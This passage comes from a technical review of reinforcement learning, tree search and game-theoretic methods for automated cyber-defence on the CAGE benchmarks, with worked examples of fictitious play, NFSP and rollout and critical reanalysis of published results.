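| Cardiff's PPO | 2,000 min | 0.0001 s | −13.69 ± 0.53 | −17.16 ± 4.41 |
| C-POMCP | None | 0.05 s | −25.05 ± 3.02 | −18.29 ± 0.13 |
| C-POMCP | None | 5 s | −13.23 ± 0.43 | −16.46 ± 0.30 |
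| C-POMCP | None | 30 s | −13.32 ± 0.18 | −16.05 ± 0.96 |
| Tree search without the causal graph | None | 30 s | −29.51 ± 2.00 | −44.27 ± 1.13 |

Against B-line, C-POMCP with 30 seconds of search leads Cardiff by 0.37. With three seeds, the standard error of that difference is about 0.32, so the result does not show that either defender is better. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler acknowledge that not all their differences are statistically significant. The gap between tree search with and without the causal graph, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

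They also describe C-POMCP as two orders of magnitude more efficient in computing time, but the saving depends on how long the defender runs. With steps of 30 seconds, as on the digital twin at KTH, a defender makes 2,880 decisions a day. At five seconds of search per decision, that is four hours of computing a day, so after a little over eight days the planner has used as much time as Cardiff's training. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison, lists only 300 minutes of training for Cardiff, which the planner would match after running for 30 hours. Planning saves computing time mainly when the network changes so often that a PPO policy would need frequent retraining.

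### What the planner knows about the attacker

The attacker's policy π<sub>A</sub> is one of the hidden variables in the planner's model. The model draws it from a prior distribution at the start, and every particle carries a copy. In principle, the filter can therefore identify the attacker's policy, since particles with the wrong policy predict the alerts badly and gradually disappear.

In the B-line scenario, however, the model's attacker policy is B-line. The same simulator moves the particles and runs the search, so the planner looks ahead using its actual opponent's policy. Cardiff's defender also trained against B-line, but it still has to recognise the attacker during the game.

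A third scenario, in which the attacker was B-line or Meander with equal probability, could have tested this recognition. With 30 seconds of search, C-POMCP scored −14.68, the midpoint of its scores against the two attackers separately. The same holds, within rounding, for all 21 combinations of search time and game length. Separate games with a randomly chosen attacker would be unlikely to match the midpoints so closely, so the scores were probably computed from the other two scenarios. If so, the experiments did not measure how well the planner does when the attacker's identity is uncertain. Knowing the attacker probably helps little when there are only two candidates, because Foley and Highnam's controller scored almost as well as one that was always given the attacker's identity.

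Hammar, Dhir and Stadler defend their use of a simulator by pointing out that nearly all existing methods assume one. This is fair for training, but a policy trained with PPO can then run without the simulator, while a planner needs it during the incident. They also prove that observations alone could not replace the simulator, because two models can produce the same observations and still give different rewards for the same action. The defender therefore needs either the model or controlled experiments.

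### The randomised network

In another test, B-line attacked a network whose user and enterprise zones had a new layout in every game. Cardiff's average fell to −429, with a standard deviation of 167. C-POMCP scored −13.32, and tree search without the causal graph scored −29.51.

Both planners have exactly the same scores and standard deviations as on the fixed network. New games would almost certainly have changed the last digits. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler say the planners do not depend on the layout within a zone, and may have reused the earlier figures for that reason.

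The defenders also had different information. A planner whose simulator contains the new layout has a correct map of each network, while Cardiff's policy, which nobody retrained, still relies on the old layout. The test supports the claim that a known change to the network requires editing a planner's model but retraining a policy like Cardiff's. It gives no evidence that planning can cope with a change nobody has entered into the model.

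### PPO with a particle filter

Le and Stadler's BF-PPO (September 2025) combines the two approaches by putting a particle filter in front of a PPO network. The filter picks an old particle at random, sets the CAGE-2 simulator to the state it represents and executes the defender's last action. It keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. The filter repeats this until it has a full set of particles, so it never finishes if no simulation can match. If one simulation in 20 matches, a set of 1,000 particles takes 20,000 simulated steps for each real step.

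The network then receives a single particle, drawn at random from the set. The particle includes information that the usual 52 bits lack, such as which decoys are running and which services the attacker has scanned, but it does not indicate how reliable the guess is. If 40% of the particles contain a compromised server, the network's input shows a compromised server in about four decisions out of ten and a clean one in the rest.

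Le and Stadler trained a policy against each attacker for 400 rounds of 100 games, or four million steps, and repeated this with four seeds. BF-PPO levelled off early, while Cardiff's method was still improving at the end. They measured training in games and not in minutes, so it remains unclear which method is faster, given how many extra simulations the filter needs. Their final scores, compared with Cardiff's published ones, were:

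| Attacker | Steps | BF-PPO | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | 30 | −3.42 | −3.41 |
| B-line | 50 | −6.24 | −6.41 |
| B-line | 100 | −12.82 | −13.76 |
| Meander | 30 | −4.22 | −5.64 |
| Meander | 50 | −6.92 | −8.69 |
| Meander | 100 | −11.56 | −16.60 |

Against B-line, the differences are small compared with the variation between games, but the improvement against Meander is large and clear. Meander wanders more, so the latest alerts are probably less informative about its location, and a filter can add more information. The filter also runs Meander's own rules in its simulator, so part of the gain comes from having an exact model of the opponent.

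### Tree search with a learned model in CAGE-4

*ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies tree search to CAGE-4, a later contest in which five cooperating defenders protect a network with a new layout in every game. Like the game-playing program MuZero, its defender learns a world model and searches in that model instead of the benchmark's simulator. The model turns observations into a list of numbers and predicts how that list and the reward will change after each action.

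The search runs 16 simulations per action and chooses by a modified upper-confidence rule:

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N*<sub>total</sub> / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average value of an action, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N*<sub>total</sub> is the number of tries across all actions. *P* is the probability that a neural network assigns to the action in advance, so the search first tries actions with high probabilities. A PPO network then learns to imitate the search's choices. After training, the defender chooses actions with this network alone, without searching.

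ACDZero scored −150.03, compared with −193.68 for a PPO defender that also represents the network as a graph. Li and colleagues report a 29.2% improvement, but it is 22.5% relative to the PPO defender's score. ACDZero needed 30,000 training games instead of 40,000, but used 2.5 times as much computation per step. Li and colleagues describe the total time as comparable, although these figures imply almost twice as much computation.

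The result is weak evidence for tree search. The version without search scored −193.68 ± 21.07, exactly the baseline's figures, so it was probably not a separate measurement. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (November 2026) reported in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that −193.68 is the published leaderboard score of a defender called KEEP. After repairing some faults in KEEP's training program, they trained it from scratch with three seeds and got final scores from −316.72 to −189.97, a spread almost three times ACDZero's lead.

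Small programming choices can matter as much. KEEP waits for its previous action to finish before it sends another. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check, KEEP's score fell by almost 100 points because the simulator deducts points for every restore command, even one it does not execute. They also measured a score of −131.34 for H-MARL Expert, a hierarchical PPO defender that uses no tree search. That score is better than ACDZero's reported result.

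Li and colleagues trained and tested ACDZero against the same scripted attacker, so its world model contains that attacker too.

### Separating knowledge from the algorithm

Hammar, Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on what knowledge of the attack model contributes. They ran PPO and Cardiff's defender with and without a particle filter. They also tried dynamic programming, which they made possible in CAGE-2 by grouping the states by three features: where the attacker is, which host it is targeting and which decoys are running. This leaves 427,500 combinations, and dynamic programming computes a plan assuming the current combination is always known. At run time, the defender estimates the combination with a particle filter and can also look ahead before acting.

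These are the average costs against B-line over 100 steps, where lower is better:

| Method | Preparation | Time per decision | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1,000 min | 0.01 s | 280 | 119 |
| Cardiff's PPO | 300 min | 0.01 s | 13.69 | 13.31 |
| Dynamic programming | 8.5 min | 0.01 s | – | 15.19 |
| The same, looking one step ahead | 8.5 min | 0.01 s | – | 13.32 |
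| C-POMCP | None | 30 s | – | 13.32 |

The filter more than halves the points plain PPO loses but hardly changes Cardiff's score. The result for plain PPO is hard to interpret because this baseline is weak. Single PPO policies in the original contest lost only 17 to 54 points in the same kind of game. Cardiff's design already includes an expert for B-line and a rule for recognising it, which may leave the filter little to add.

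Once a defender has suitable knowledge of the network and the attacker, the choice of algorithm barely affects the score on the unchanged network. Cardiff's PPO with a filter, dynamic programming with lookahead and C-POMCP all score within 0.01 of each other. Tree search without the causal graph also has a correct simulator but loses more than twice as many points, so C-POMCP's advantage over it comes from using the causal graph to exclude actions. Hammar, Li and colleagues describe C-POMCP as tailored to CAGE-2 and say that it cannot be applied directly to their own test network.

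Dynamic programming succeeds even though its plan treats the attacker's position and target as known, and BF-PPO also does well with one guess at a time. With the right attack model, a few alerts probably leave little doubt about what a CAGE-2 attacker is doing, though a real intruder may be much harder to follow.

The algorithm affects how much computing a defender needs, when it needs it and how consistent the results are. On a test network with eight virtual servers, Hammar, Li and colleagues measured an average cost of 19.71 for PPO and 20.12 for dynamic programming with lookahead. The standard deviation was 9.32 for PPO and 0.45 for dynamic programming, and they often had to restart PPO with other seeds before it found a good policy. Preparation took 80 minutes for PPO and 17 for dynamic programming, but dynamic programming also needed a 19-second search before each decision.

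Planning had a clear advantage when the environment changed and the model was updated to match. In one CAGE-2 test, decoys stopped working after step 20. Cardiff's cost rose to 57.45, compared with 38.71 for C-POMCP and 37.89 for dynamic programming with its longest lookahead. Dynamic programming without lookahead did worse than Cardiff, at 61.72. Its policy was also computed from a model, but it was fixed before the change. The two planners with lower costs searched again, using a simulator in which decoys no longer worked.

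Neither comparison tested a planner whose simulator contained the wrong attacker. Foley and Highnam had tested PPO with the wrong attacker by swapping B-line and Meander, and its losses grew five- to sixfold. Hammar, Li and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong model to future work. Their planner can adapt to a new attacker policy only after someone updates the model.

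## Learning against an attacker that adapts

The attackers in CAGE-2 follow a script and never react to the defence. A real intruder may notice that the defender always restores the same server first, and go elsewhere. *Trident* (2026) tested four leading defenders for CAGE-4 against language-model attackers that search for weaknesses in a defender's policy. The defenders' performance, which is scored in penalties, fell by 628% on average, to roughly seven times the usual loss. Scripted attackers had not exposed these weaknesses. Designers still train against scripts, however. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (October 2026) trained PPO defenders on CAGE-2 against an attacker that switches at random between two fixed policies.

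Adding more scripts helps only against attackers that somebody has thought of. The game-theoretic approach is to look for a defender policy that holds up against every attacker policy the model allows, including the most harmful one.

### The worst the attacker could do

Let *J*(π<sub>D</sub>, π<sub>A</sub>) be the defender's expected total reward when the defender follows π<sub>D</sub> and the attacker follows π<sub>A</sub>. Against a known attacker, the defender simply maximises *J*. In a game, it solves

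max<sub>π<sub>D</sub></sub> min<sub>π<sub>A</sub></sub> *J*(π<sub>D</sub>, π<sub>A</sub>)

The designer no longer has to specify how the attacker chooses its actions, because the computation finds the choice that is worst for the defender. The designer still has to supply the other three parts of the attack model: the possible actions, their chances of success and the alerts they cause.

This form assumes a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. At a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the other's. Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium:

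δ = max<sub>π′<sub>D</sub></sub> *J*(π′<sub>D</sub>, π<sub>A</sub>) − min<sub>π′<sub>A</sub></sub> *J*(π<sub>D</sub>, π′<sub>A</sub>)

This is the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses, and it is zero at an equilibrium.

Consider a game with a single decision on each side and these rewards for the defender:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | 0 | −1 |
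| Wait | −4 | 0 |

If the defender always waits, the attacker attacks and the defender loses 4. If it always responds, the attacker stays away and the defender loses 1 on an unnecessary response. If it responds with probability *x*, it loses 4(1 − *x*) on average when the attacker attacks and *x* when the attacker does not. The two losses are equal at *x* = 0.8, and at any other value one of them is above 0.8. The defender should therefore respond at random 80% of the time, which limits its average loss to 0.8 whatever the attacker does.

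Let *y* be the probability that the attacker attacks. The defender loses 1 − *y* by responding and 4*y* by waiting. These losses are equal when *y* = 0.2. At the equilibrium, the defender responds with probability 0.8, the attacker attacks with probability 0.2, and the value of the game is −0.8. If both players instead chose by tossing a coin, the defender could get −0.5 by switching to its best response, and the attacker could reduce the defender's reward to −2 by switching to its own. The exploitability would be the difference between these rewards, 1.5.

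### Fictitious play by hand

Two equations solve this game, but a network with many states needs a method that works by repeated play. If each player only answered the opponent's last move, they would never settle. When the defender waits, the attacker attacks. The defender then starts responding, so the attacker stays away, and the defender goes back to waiting. Over each four-round cycle, the defender loses 4 once and 1 once, an average of 1.25 per round, which is worse than the equilibrium.

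In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses the best action against the opponent's average behaviour over all earlier rounds. In the small game, the defender responds when the attacker has attacked in more than 20% of rounds so far, and the attacker attacks when the defender has responded in fewer than 80%. Suppose the attacker attacks and the defender responds in the first round. Suppose also that the defender waits when the attack rate is exactly 20%, and the attacker stays away when the response rate is exactly 80%.

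| Round | Defender | Attacker | Responses so far | Attacks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Responds | Attacks | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Responds | Stays away | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | Responds | Stays away | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | Responds | Stays away | 100% | 25% |
| 5 | Responds | Stays away | 100% | 20% |
| 6 | Waits | Stays away | 83% | 17% |
| 7 | Waits | Stays away | 71% | 14% |
| 8 | Waits | Attacks | 63% | 25% |
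| 9 | Responds | Attacks | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | Responds | Attacks | 70% | 40% |

The averages keep swinging, but by less and less. After 100 rounds they are 86% and 26%, with an exploitability of 0.12. After 1,000 rounds they are 80.1% and 19.2%, with an exploitability of 0.03. The single moves never settle, since each is always a definite "respond" or "wait". Only the averages approach the equilibrium, so a program that kept just its latest best response would have an exploitable policy.

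In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies in fictitious play always converge to an equilibrium if the best responses are exact. A longer game has a separate decision for every history of alerts and actions, so a table of complete policies grows exponentially with game size. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) introduces a form of fictitious play whose computation grows only linearly with game size. It also introduces a version that learns from sampled games without calculating every branch.

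### Neural fictitious self-play

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) replaced the remaining tables with neural networks. Its method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), gives each player two networks. One learns a best response to the opponent, and the other learns the average of the player's past best responses.

The best-response network learns by Q-learning. It estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards, where *s* is everything the player has seen and done so far. The network chooses the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random one. In the small game, against an attacker who attacks 40% of the time, the estimates would approach −0.6 for responding and −1.6 for waiting, so the best response is to respond.

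Training repeats these steps:

1. Before each game, choose the best-response network with probability η and the average-policy network otherwise. Play the whole game with the chosen network.
2. Store every step (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s*′) in the first memory, which keeps only recent play.
3. If the best-response network was playing, also store the pair (*s*, *a*) in the second memory.
4. Train the best-response network on the first memory by reducing the error [*r* + max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]². The estimate for *s*′ comes from an older copy of the network, which makes learning steadier.
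5. Train the average-policy network on the second memory by reducing −log Π(*a* | *s*), where Π is the probability it gives to the stored action.

Step 5 is supervised learning, the kind of training that teaches a program to label pictures. After the ten rounds in the table, the average-policy network would learn to respond with probability 0.7.

The two memories discard old data differently. The first drops its oldest entries, because the opponent has changed since they were recorded. The second is a reservoir, a random sample in which every past best response has the same chance of remaining. If it has room for 2 million pairs and the player has produced 10 million, each pair has a 20% chance of being in it. Fictitious play needs an average over the whole history, and the reservoir provides one without storing everything. When Heinrich and Silver replaced it with a window of recent behaviour,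 learning diverged.

The mixing parameter η sets how often a player uses its best response instead of its average policy. Each player should learn against the opponent's average policy, so both should mostly play their averages. But a player that only played its average would produce no examples of its best response for the second memory. Heinrich and Silver used η = 0.1, or one game out of ten, and progress stalled with η = 0.5.

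They tested the method on poker, where hidden cards are analogous to hidden intrusions. In Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06. Ordinary deep Q-learning remained highly exploitable, partly because it always picks a single action, and even its average behaviour did not approach an equilibrium. In Limit Texas Hold'em, NFSP lost to each of the three best programs from a 2014 competition by 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. This was a strong result, since NFSP had received no advice about poker and a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand. The convergence in Leduc is only an experimental finding, because the proof for exact fictitious play does not cover neural networks that only approximately learn a best response.

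The method in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) outperformed NFSP at poker, but NFSP remains in use for security games. One example is *Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026), where two ordinary Q-learners kept cycling through responses to each other's latest policy.

### Actions that change with the situation

NFSP's networks have one output for every action, which suits poker, where a player has about three choices. *Solving Large-Scale Extensive-Form Network Security Games via Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game with far more actions, in which a defender moves several patrols around a graph to catch an attacker before the attacker reaches a target. With four patrols on 100 nodes there are 100<sup>4</sup>, or 100 million, joint actions, but only moves to neighbouring nodes are legal, and the legal moves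 change at every step.

Their method, NSG-NFSP, makes four changes:

- The best-response network takes a situation and one legal action as input and returns a single value. The program runs it once for each legal action and picks the highest value.
- The average-policy network scores the legal actions in the same way and turns the scores into probabilities.
- The attacker can choose a whole route or target at the start, so that it does not spend many games wandering along paths that lead nowhere.
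- A separate program first describes each node by a list of numbers that reflects its position in the graph.

On smaller test graphs, removing any of the first three changes made the results much worse. The fourth mattered mainly on the larger of these graphs.

To test the finished defender, Xue and colleagues trained a new attacker against it for 200,000 games and then counted how often the defender won:

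| Graph and time limit | NSG-NFSP | Random moves | Always chasing the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grid, 70 steps | 17.7% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Artificial grid, 90 steps | 12.1% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Artificial grid, 300 steps | 8.3% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Singapore roads, 30 steps | 12.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Singapore roads, 300 steps | 7.2% | 0.6% | 0% |

An older exact method ran out of memory in all five cases. NSG-NFSP was clearly better than the simple rules in four of them, but its small lead on the grid with 300 steps could be due to chance. It lost at least 82% of games, and nobody knows how much better an optimal defender would do. These figures may also overstate worst-case performance, because a learned attacker may not be the best possible one. Training took three to four days on the grid and about a week on the roads.

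The "network" here is a road map. The defender always knows where the attacker is, while the attacker sees only the patrols' starting positions. In security response, by contrast, the defender has to infer the intruder's position from alerts. The first two changes should carry over to computer networks, where the available actions also depend on the situation, but the win rates do not.

### PPO against PPO on four nodes

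Hammar and Stadler (2020) took a more direct approach in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, using PPO to train an attacker and a defender against each other at the same time. Their network has four nodes: the attacker's computer, two intermediate machines and the target data server.

Each node has a defence value from 0 to 9 against each of four types of attack, and a detection value for its ability to detect attacks. In every round, the attacker scans a node or raises one attack value on it by 1. If that value exceeds the matching defence value, the attacker takes the node and its neighbours become visible. If it does not, the defender detects the attacker with a probability of one tenth of the node's detection value. Meanwhile, the defender raises one defence or detection value by 1. The attacker wins by taking the data server, and the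 defender wins by detecting the attacker. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

Even this toy network has up to 10<sup>36</sup> combinations of values. To make learning easier, Hammar and Stadler split each action into two choices, first the node *n* and then the type of attack or defence *a*:

π(*a*, *n* | *o*) = π(*n* | *o*) · π(*a* | *n*, *o*)

Splitting the action into two choices takes 4 + 5 = 9 outputs, while a single choice would take 4 × 5 = 20. Against fixed opponents, PPO with the split action did better than plain PPO in all three scenarios tested, and the policies settled after about 500 training rounds.

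When both sides learn, each faces an opponent that keeps changing, and a policy can become so specialised against the current opponent that it fails against others. Hammar and Stadler therefore saved both players' policies in an opponent pool every 50 training rounds and had the learners play some games against these old policies. The policies settled after about 1,000 rounds in the two scenarios with strong initial defences, but in the third, with weak defences, they swung back and forth with growing amplitude over 10,000 rounds.

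The pool resembles fictitious play because the learner faces the opponent's past policies as well as its current one. But the method returns the latest policy, while in fictitious play only the average policy has to converge, which may explain part of the failure. The policies that did converge against a learning opponent gave several actions a substantial probability, while those trained against fixed opponents were mostly deterministic. The small game with two actions shows the same difference, because there is a simple best response to a fixed attacker, while an adaptive attacker exploits any predictable behavior.

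### Threshold Fictitious Self-Play

Three years later, Hammar and Stadler used fictitious play again, this time for the 31-device network whose alert distributions they had estimated from a digital twin. The defender again has seven measures, and the attacker decides when to start an intrusion and when to abandon it. The defender gains 20/*l* points for taking a measure during an intrusion, where *l* is the number of measures left, and loses 2/*l* for taking one when there is no intrusion. It also loses 1 point for each step of an intrusion in which it takes no new measure.

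The threshold theorem gives the defender's best response seven thresholds on its belief. Hammar and Stadler prove a matching result for the attacker, who needs 14 thresholds on the probability that the defender is about to act. For each number of measures left, one threshold tells the attacker when it is safe to start and another when to give up. Their method, T-FP, repeats three steps:

1. Each player learns the thresholds of a best response to the other's current policy, by the same random trial changes as in T-SPSA.
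2. It adds these thresholds to a collection of all those it has learned so far.
3. Its new policy is a random mixture of the policies in the collection.

The collection replaces NFSP's second memory and average-policy network. It can be exact because each best response is only 7 or 14 numbers.

Hammar and Stadler ran 500 iterations with each of four random seeds, and each run took about five hours. The results levelled off after about 100 iterations, when the approximate exploitability was small. T-FP converged much faster than NFSP, but NFSP does not use the threshold structure, so the comparison is more evidence that the theorem is useful than that NFSP is flawed. The exploitability is approximate because it is calculated from learned best responses, so if the program fails to find a good attack, the defender looks safer than it is.

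Hammar and Stadler also tried a version of heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) for games in which only one player lacks information. HSVI keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game at each belief. It simulates play towards beliefs where the bounds are far apart, tightens them there, and stops when the gap at the starting belief is small enough. It needs the transition and alert probabilities, whereas NFSP can learn from samples alone. HSVI reached an error below 5 within an hour, faster than they had expected, but an error of 5 is still considerable when the penalty for a step of intrusion is 1.

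The bounds show that the defender does worst when it believes the probability of intrusion is about 0.25, because it is unsure but not yet suspicious enough to act. When it is certain of an intrusion (a belief of 1), it loses nothing, because the attacker expects a response and gives up.

On the digital twin, Hammar and Stadler compared the learned policy with a rule based on Snort, which took the next defensive measure once Snort had dropped 100 packets. Intrusions lasted an average of two steps (60 seconds) against the learned policy and three steps (90 seconds) against the Snort rule. The learned policy blocked more attack traffic than the Snort rule, but also slightly more customer traffic. A third rule, which acted on any alert, nearly eliminated intrusions by blocking almost everyone. As the attacker learned, the learned defender's reward rose while the reward for both fixed rules fell.

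This is good evidence that an adaptive attacker can gradually make a fixed rule less effective. It is weaker evidence against Snort, because Hammar and Stadler chose the 100-packet limit and did not report tuning it to the game's rewards.

### Splitting a large network into small games

T-FP decides when to act but not where. *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) studies a network of 64 nodes, where the defender can move a node to another zone, redirect its traffic, shut it down or reset its accounts. A node's state consists of its zone (one of six), whether the attacker has discovered it, and whether the attacker has compromised it. This gives 24 states per node and about 10<sup>88</sup> for the network.

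The method splits the game in three stages. The first stage divides the network into ten workflows, groups of nodes that together provide one service, and treats each workflow as a separate game. The second gives every node within a workflow its own game. Shutting down one node can interrupt others that depend on it, so the node's reward is adjusted to include this effect. The third stage separates the choice of which action to take on a node from the choice of when to take it. The choice of action depends only on the node's zone, and the choice of timing is a stopping problem. The solution to the stopping problem is a curve through the space of beliefs, which the method approximates with a straight line.

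Hammar and Stadler prove that, under their assumptions, best responses in the small games together form a best response in the whole game. A computer can solve the small games in parallel, so doubling the number of processors roughly doubles the size of network it can handle. Their algorithm learns the attacker's best responses with PPO and combines them by fictitious play. It approached an equilibrium in the simulator and on the digital twin, while NFSP made little progress in the same time.

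The proof depends on assumptions that remove much of what makes a network a network:

- The alerts at a node depend only on the state of that node.
- An attack on a node succeeds or fails regardless of which other nodes the attacker holds.
- Any defensive action on a node removes the attacker from it completely.
- Apart from the gateway, each node belongs to exactly one workflow, and the connections form a tree.

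The second assumption limits the result most. An intruder usually breaks into one machine in order to reach the next, and attack graphs are designed to describe this. In the decomposed game, a compromised web server does not make the database behind it any easier to attack. The solution is therefore convincing for many loosely connected machines but less suited to an intruder who moves through the network step by step. Hammar and Stadler also had to ignore some redundant links in their own test network to make it a tree.

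### Growing a set of policies

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses a different method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) describes it as a loop. The program starts with a few policies on each side and simulates every pair to fill in a table of rewards. It solves that table for an equilibrium, trains a best response to each side's mixture of policies, adds the two new policies and repeats the process. It stops when neither new policy improves on its own side's current mixture.

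In the small game, suppose the defender starts with only the policy of waiting, and the attacker with only the policy of staying away. The attacker's best response is to attack, so the program adds that policy. The defender's best response to attacks is to respond, so the program adds that too. The table is now complete, and solving it gives exactly 0.8 and 0.2, whereas fictitious play was still slightly off after 1,000 rounds. On a real network, however, each best response takes a full training run, and ten policies per side mean 100 pairs to simulate. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* focuses on allocating those simulations well, and reaches lower exploitability than three earlier allocation methods with the same number of simulations.

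Computing the best responses is the hard part of the loop. *CyGym* (2025) considers a defender that can act on any subset of the devices in a network. With 30 devices, that gives over a billion choices per step. Its method, DOAR, searches these choices using a learned value estimate. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) adds a neural network that narrows the choices first, so that DOAR can handle larger systems. The paper notes that the loop is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium only if the best responses are exact, and that computing exact ones is infeasible in games of this size.

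*PoolFlip* (2025) reports that defenders trained with PSRO could handle a wider range of changing attackers in a game where two players secretly compete for control of resources. The game does not model the network itself. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) extends CAGE-4, which trains only defenders, so that both sides evolve, and examines whether this lowers either side's peak performance. Outside network defence, *GPT-Red* (2026) found that language models trained against learning attackers became more robust than those trained against fixed attackers.

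### What worst-case play costs

An equilibrium policy guards against the worst attacker and gives up the chance to do better against others. In the small game it loses 0.8 per round whoever attacks:

| Defender | Attacks in 5% of rounds | In 20% | In 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | −0.20 | −0.80 | −2.40 |
| Always responds | −0.95 | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| Equilibrium policy | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

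If attacks are rare, the equilibrium policy loses four times as much as waiting, and nearly all of that loss comes from needless interruption. A company that knows attacks are rare should use that knowledge, but doing so is risky because an attacker who learns that the defender always waits can make it lose 4 per round. The equilibrium policy also acts at random, so the same alerts can lead to different responses on different days, which is hard to reconcile with the predictability that organisations value in a playbook.

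The zero-sum assumption adds to the caution. In the small game, the attacker gains 1 point when the defender responds and there is no attack, but few real intruders benefit from a false alarm. If the attacker instead gets 4 points for an ignored attack, 0 for staying away, and loses 4 when caught, it gains from attacking only if the defender responds less than half the time. Responding slightly more often than that would deter this attacker, and the defender would lose about 0.5 points per round to needless responses instead of 0.8. To choose this lower rate, the defender has to know what the attacker stands to lose, and assuming the worst case was meant to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

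T-FP also assumes that the attacker sees everything, including the defender's belief. This makes the policy safe against an insider or an intruder who has broken into the monitoring system, but most attackers know much less. Hammar and Stadler do not report how much reward the defender loses because of this assumption.

In other respects, the worst case is too mild. The T-FP attacker optimises only when to start and when to stop, not which commands to run, so it cannot learn to avoid the noisy scans. The hand-set rewards are also a problem, because the defender loses 2 points for needlessly blocking the gateway for every customer, the same as for two steps, or one minute, of intrusion. The game then ends without counting how long the customers stay locked out. An equilibrium for these rewards could be a poor policy for a company that sells through its website.

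The defender still needs the attacker's policy, π<sub>A</sub>, to update its belief. In the game with 64 nodes, Hammar and Stadler assume that each player knows the other's policy for the current step. A real defender would not know the intruder's policy, so it would have to update its belief as if the intruder were following the equilibrium.

Self-play can therefore find new ways to combine known attacker actions, but not actions missing from the simulator. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) handles new attacker actions by first training attacker policies that use them and then adapting the defender. Because the CAGE-2 reward gives little information about how far an attack has progressed, a hand-designed tree of intermediate goals guides the attacker's training. Someone must still notice the new action and program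 its effects into the simulator before either player can learn about it.

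## Correcting a wrong attack model while the system runs

When the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, security researchers first took it for a version of Petya, a known ransomware, so many organisations responded as they would to ordinary ransomware. The attackers turned out to want destruction, not money, and the mistake had delayed effective responses. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, use this case as an example of misspecification. A defender's model is misspecified when the truth is not among the possibilities it considers. More evidence cannot fix this, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero.

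The earlier methods in Hammar's thesis assume that the defender's model is correct. Conjectural Online Learning (COL) drops this assumption and adjusts the model while the system runs. *Adaptive Security Response Strategies Through Conjectural Online Learning* (2025) is the published version of this work.

### Conjectures about the model and the attacker

COL uses a simple game about an advanced persistent threat, a skilled attacker who stays in a network for a long time. The state is the number of compromised servers. In each step, the attacker may try to compromise one more server, and the defender may restore all of them, which interrupts service. The defender sees only a weighted count of alerts, while the attacker sees everything, including the defender's conjectures.

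The defender is unsure about two things. The first is a set of model parameters θ, such as the attacker's chance of success or the number of clients, which affects how many false alerts occur. The other is the attacker's lookahead, the number of steps ahead that the attacker plans. The defender keeps a probability distribution over the candidates for each. After each alert count *o*, it updates the distribution over θ:

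ρ<sub>*t*</sub>(θ) = P(*o* | θ, *b*) · ρ<sub>*t*−1</sub>(θ) / Σ<sub>θ′</sub> P(*o* | θ′, *b*) · ρ<sub>*t*−1</sub>(θ′)

Here *b* is the defender's belief about the number of compromised servers before the count arrived. The update for the lookahead has the same form.

In every step, the defender then does the following:

1. Draw one θ and one lookahead at random from the updated distributions.
2. Update the belief about the servers, assuming the attacker policy conjectured in the previous step.
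3. Compute what an attacker with this lookahead would do if θ were true.
4. Compute its own best action against that attacker, and take it.

The defender plans as if the candidates it has drawn were true, rather than looking for an action that would be tolerable under several of them.

### Rollout

Steps 3 and 4 use rollout, a method for improving an existing policy by looking ahead. The planner tries out different actions for the next ℓ steps and assumes that the old policy, called the base policy, takes over afterwards. It chooses the actions that minimise

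E[ Σ<sub>*j*=0</sub><sup>ℓ−1</sup> γ<sup>*j*</sup> · *c*(*s*<sub>*t*+*j*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*+*j*</sub>) + γ<sup>ℓ</sup> · *J*<sub>base</sub>(*b*<sub>*t*+ℓ</sub>) ]

where *c* is the cost of a step and *J*<sub>base</sub> is the estimated cost of continuing with the base policy. The defender carries out only the first action, reads the next alert count and repeats the calculation.

For example, suppose restoring costs 1 now and the base policy would then cost 4 on average, while waiting costs 0.6 now and the base policy would then cost 6. With ℓ = 1 and γ = 0.99, restoring costs 4.96 in total and waiting costs 6.54, so the defender restores, even if the base policy would have waited.

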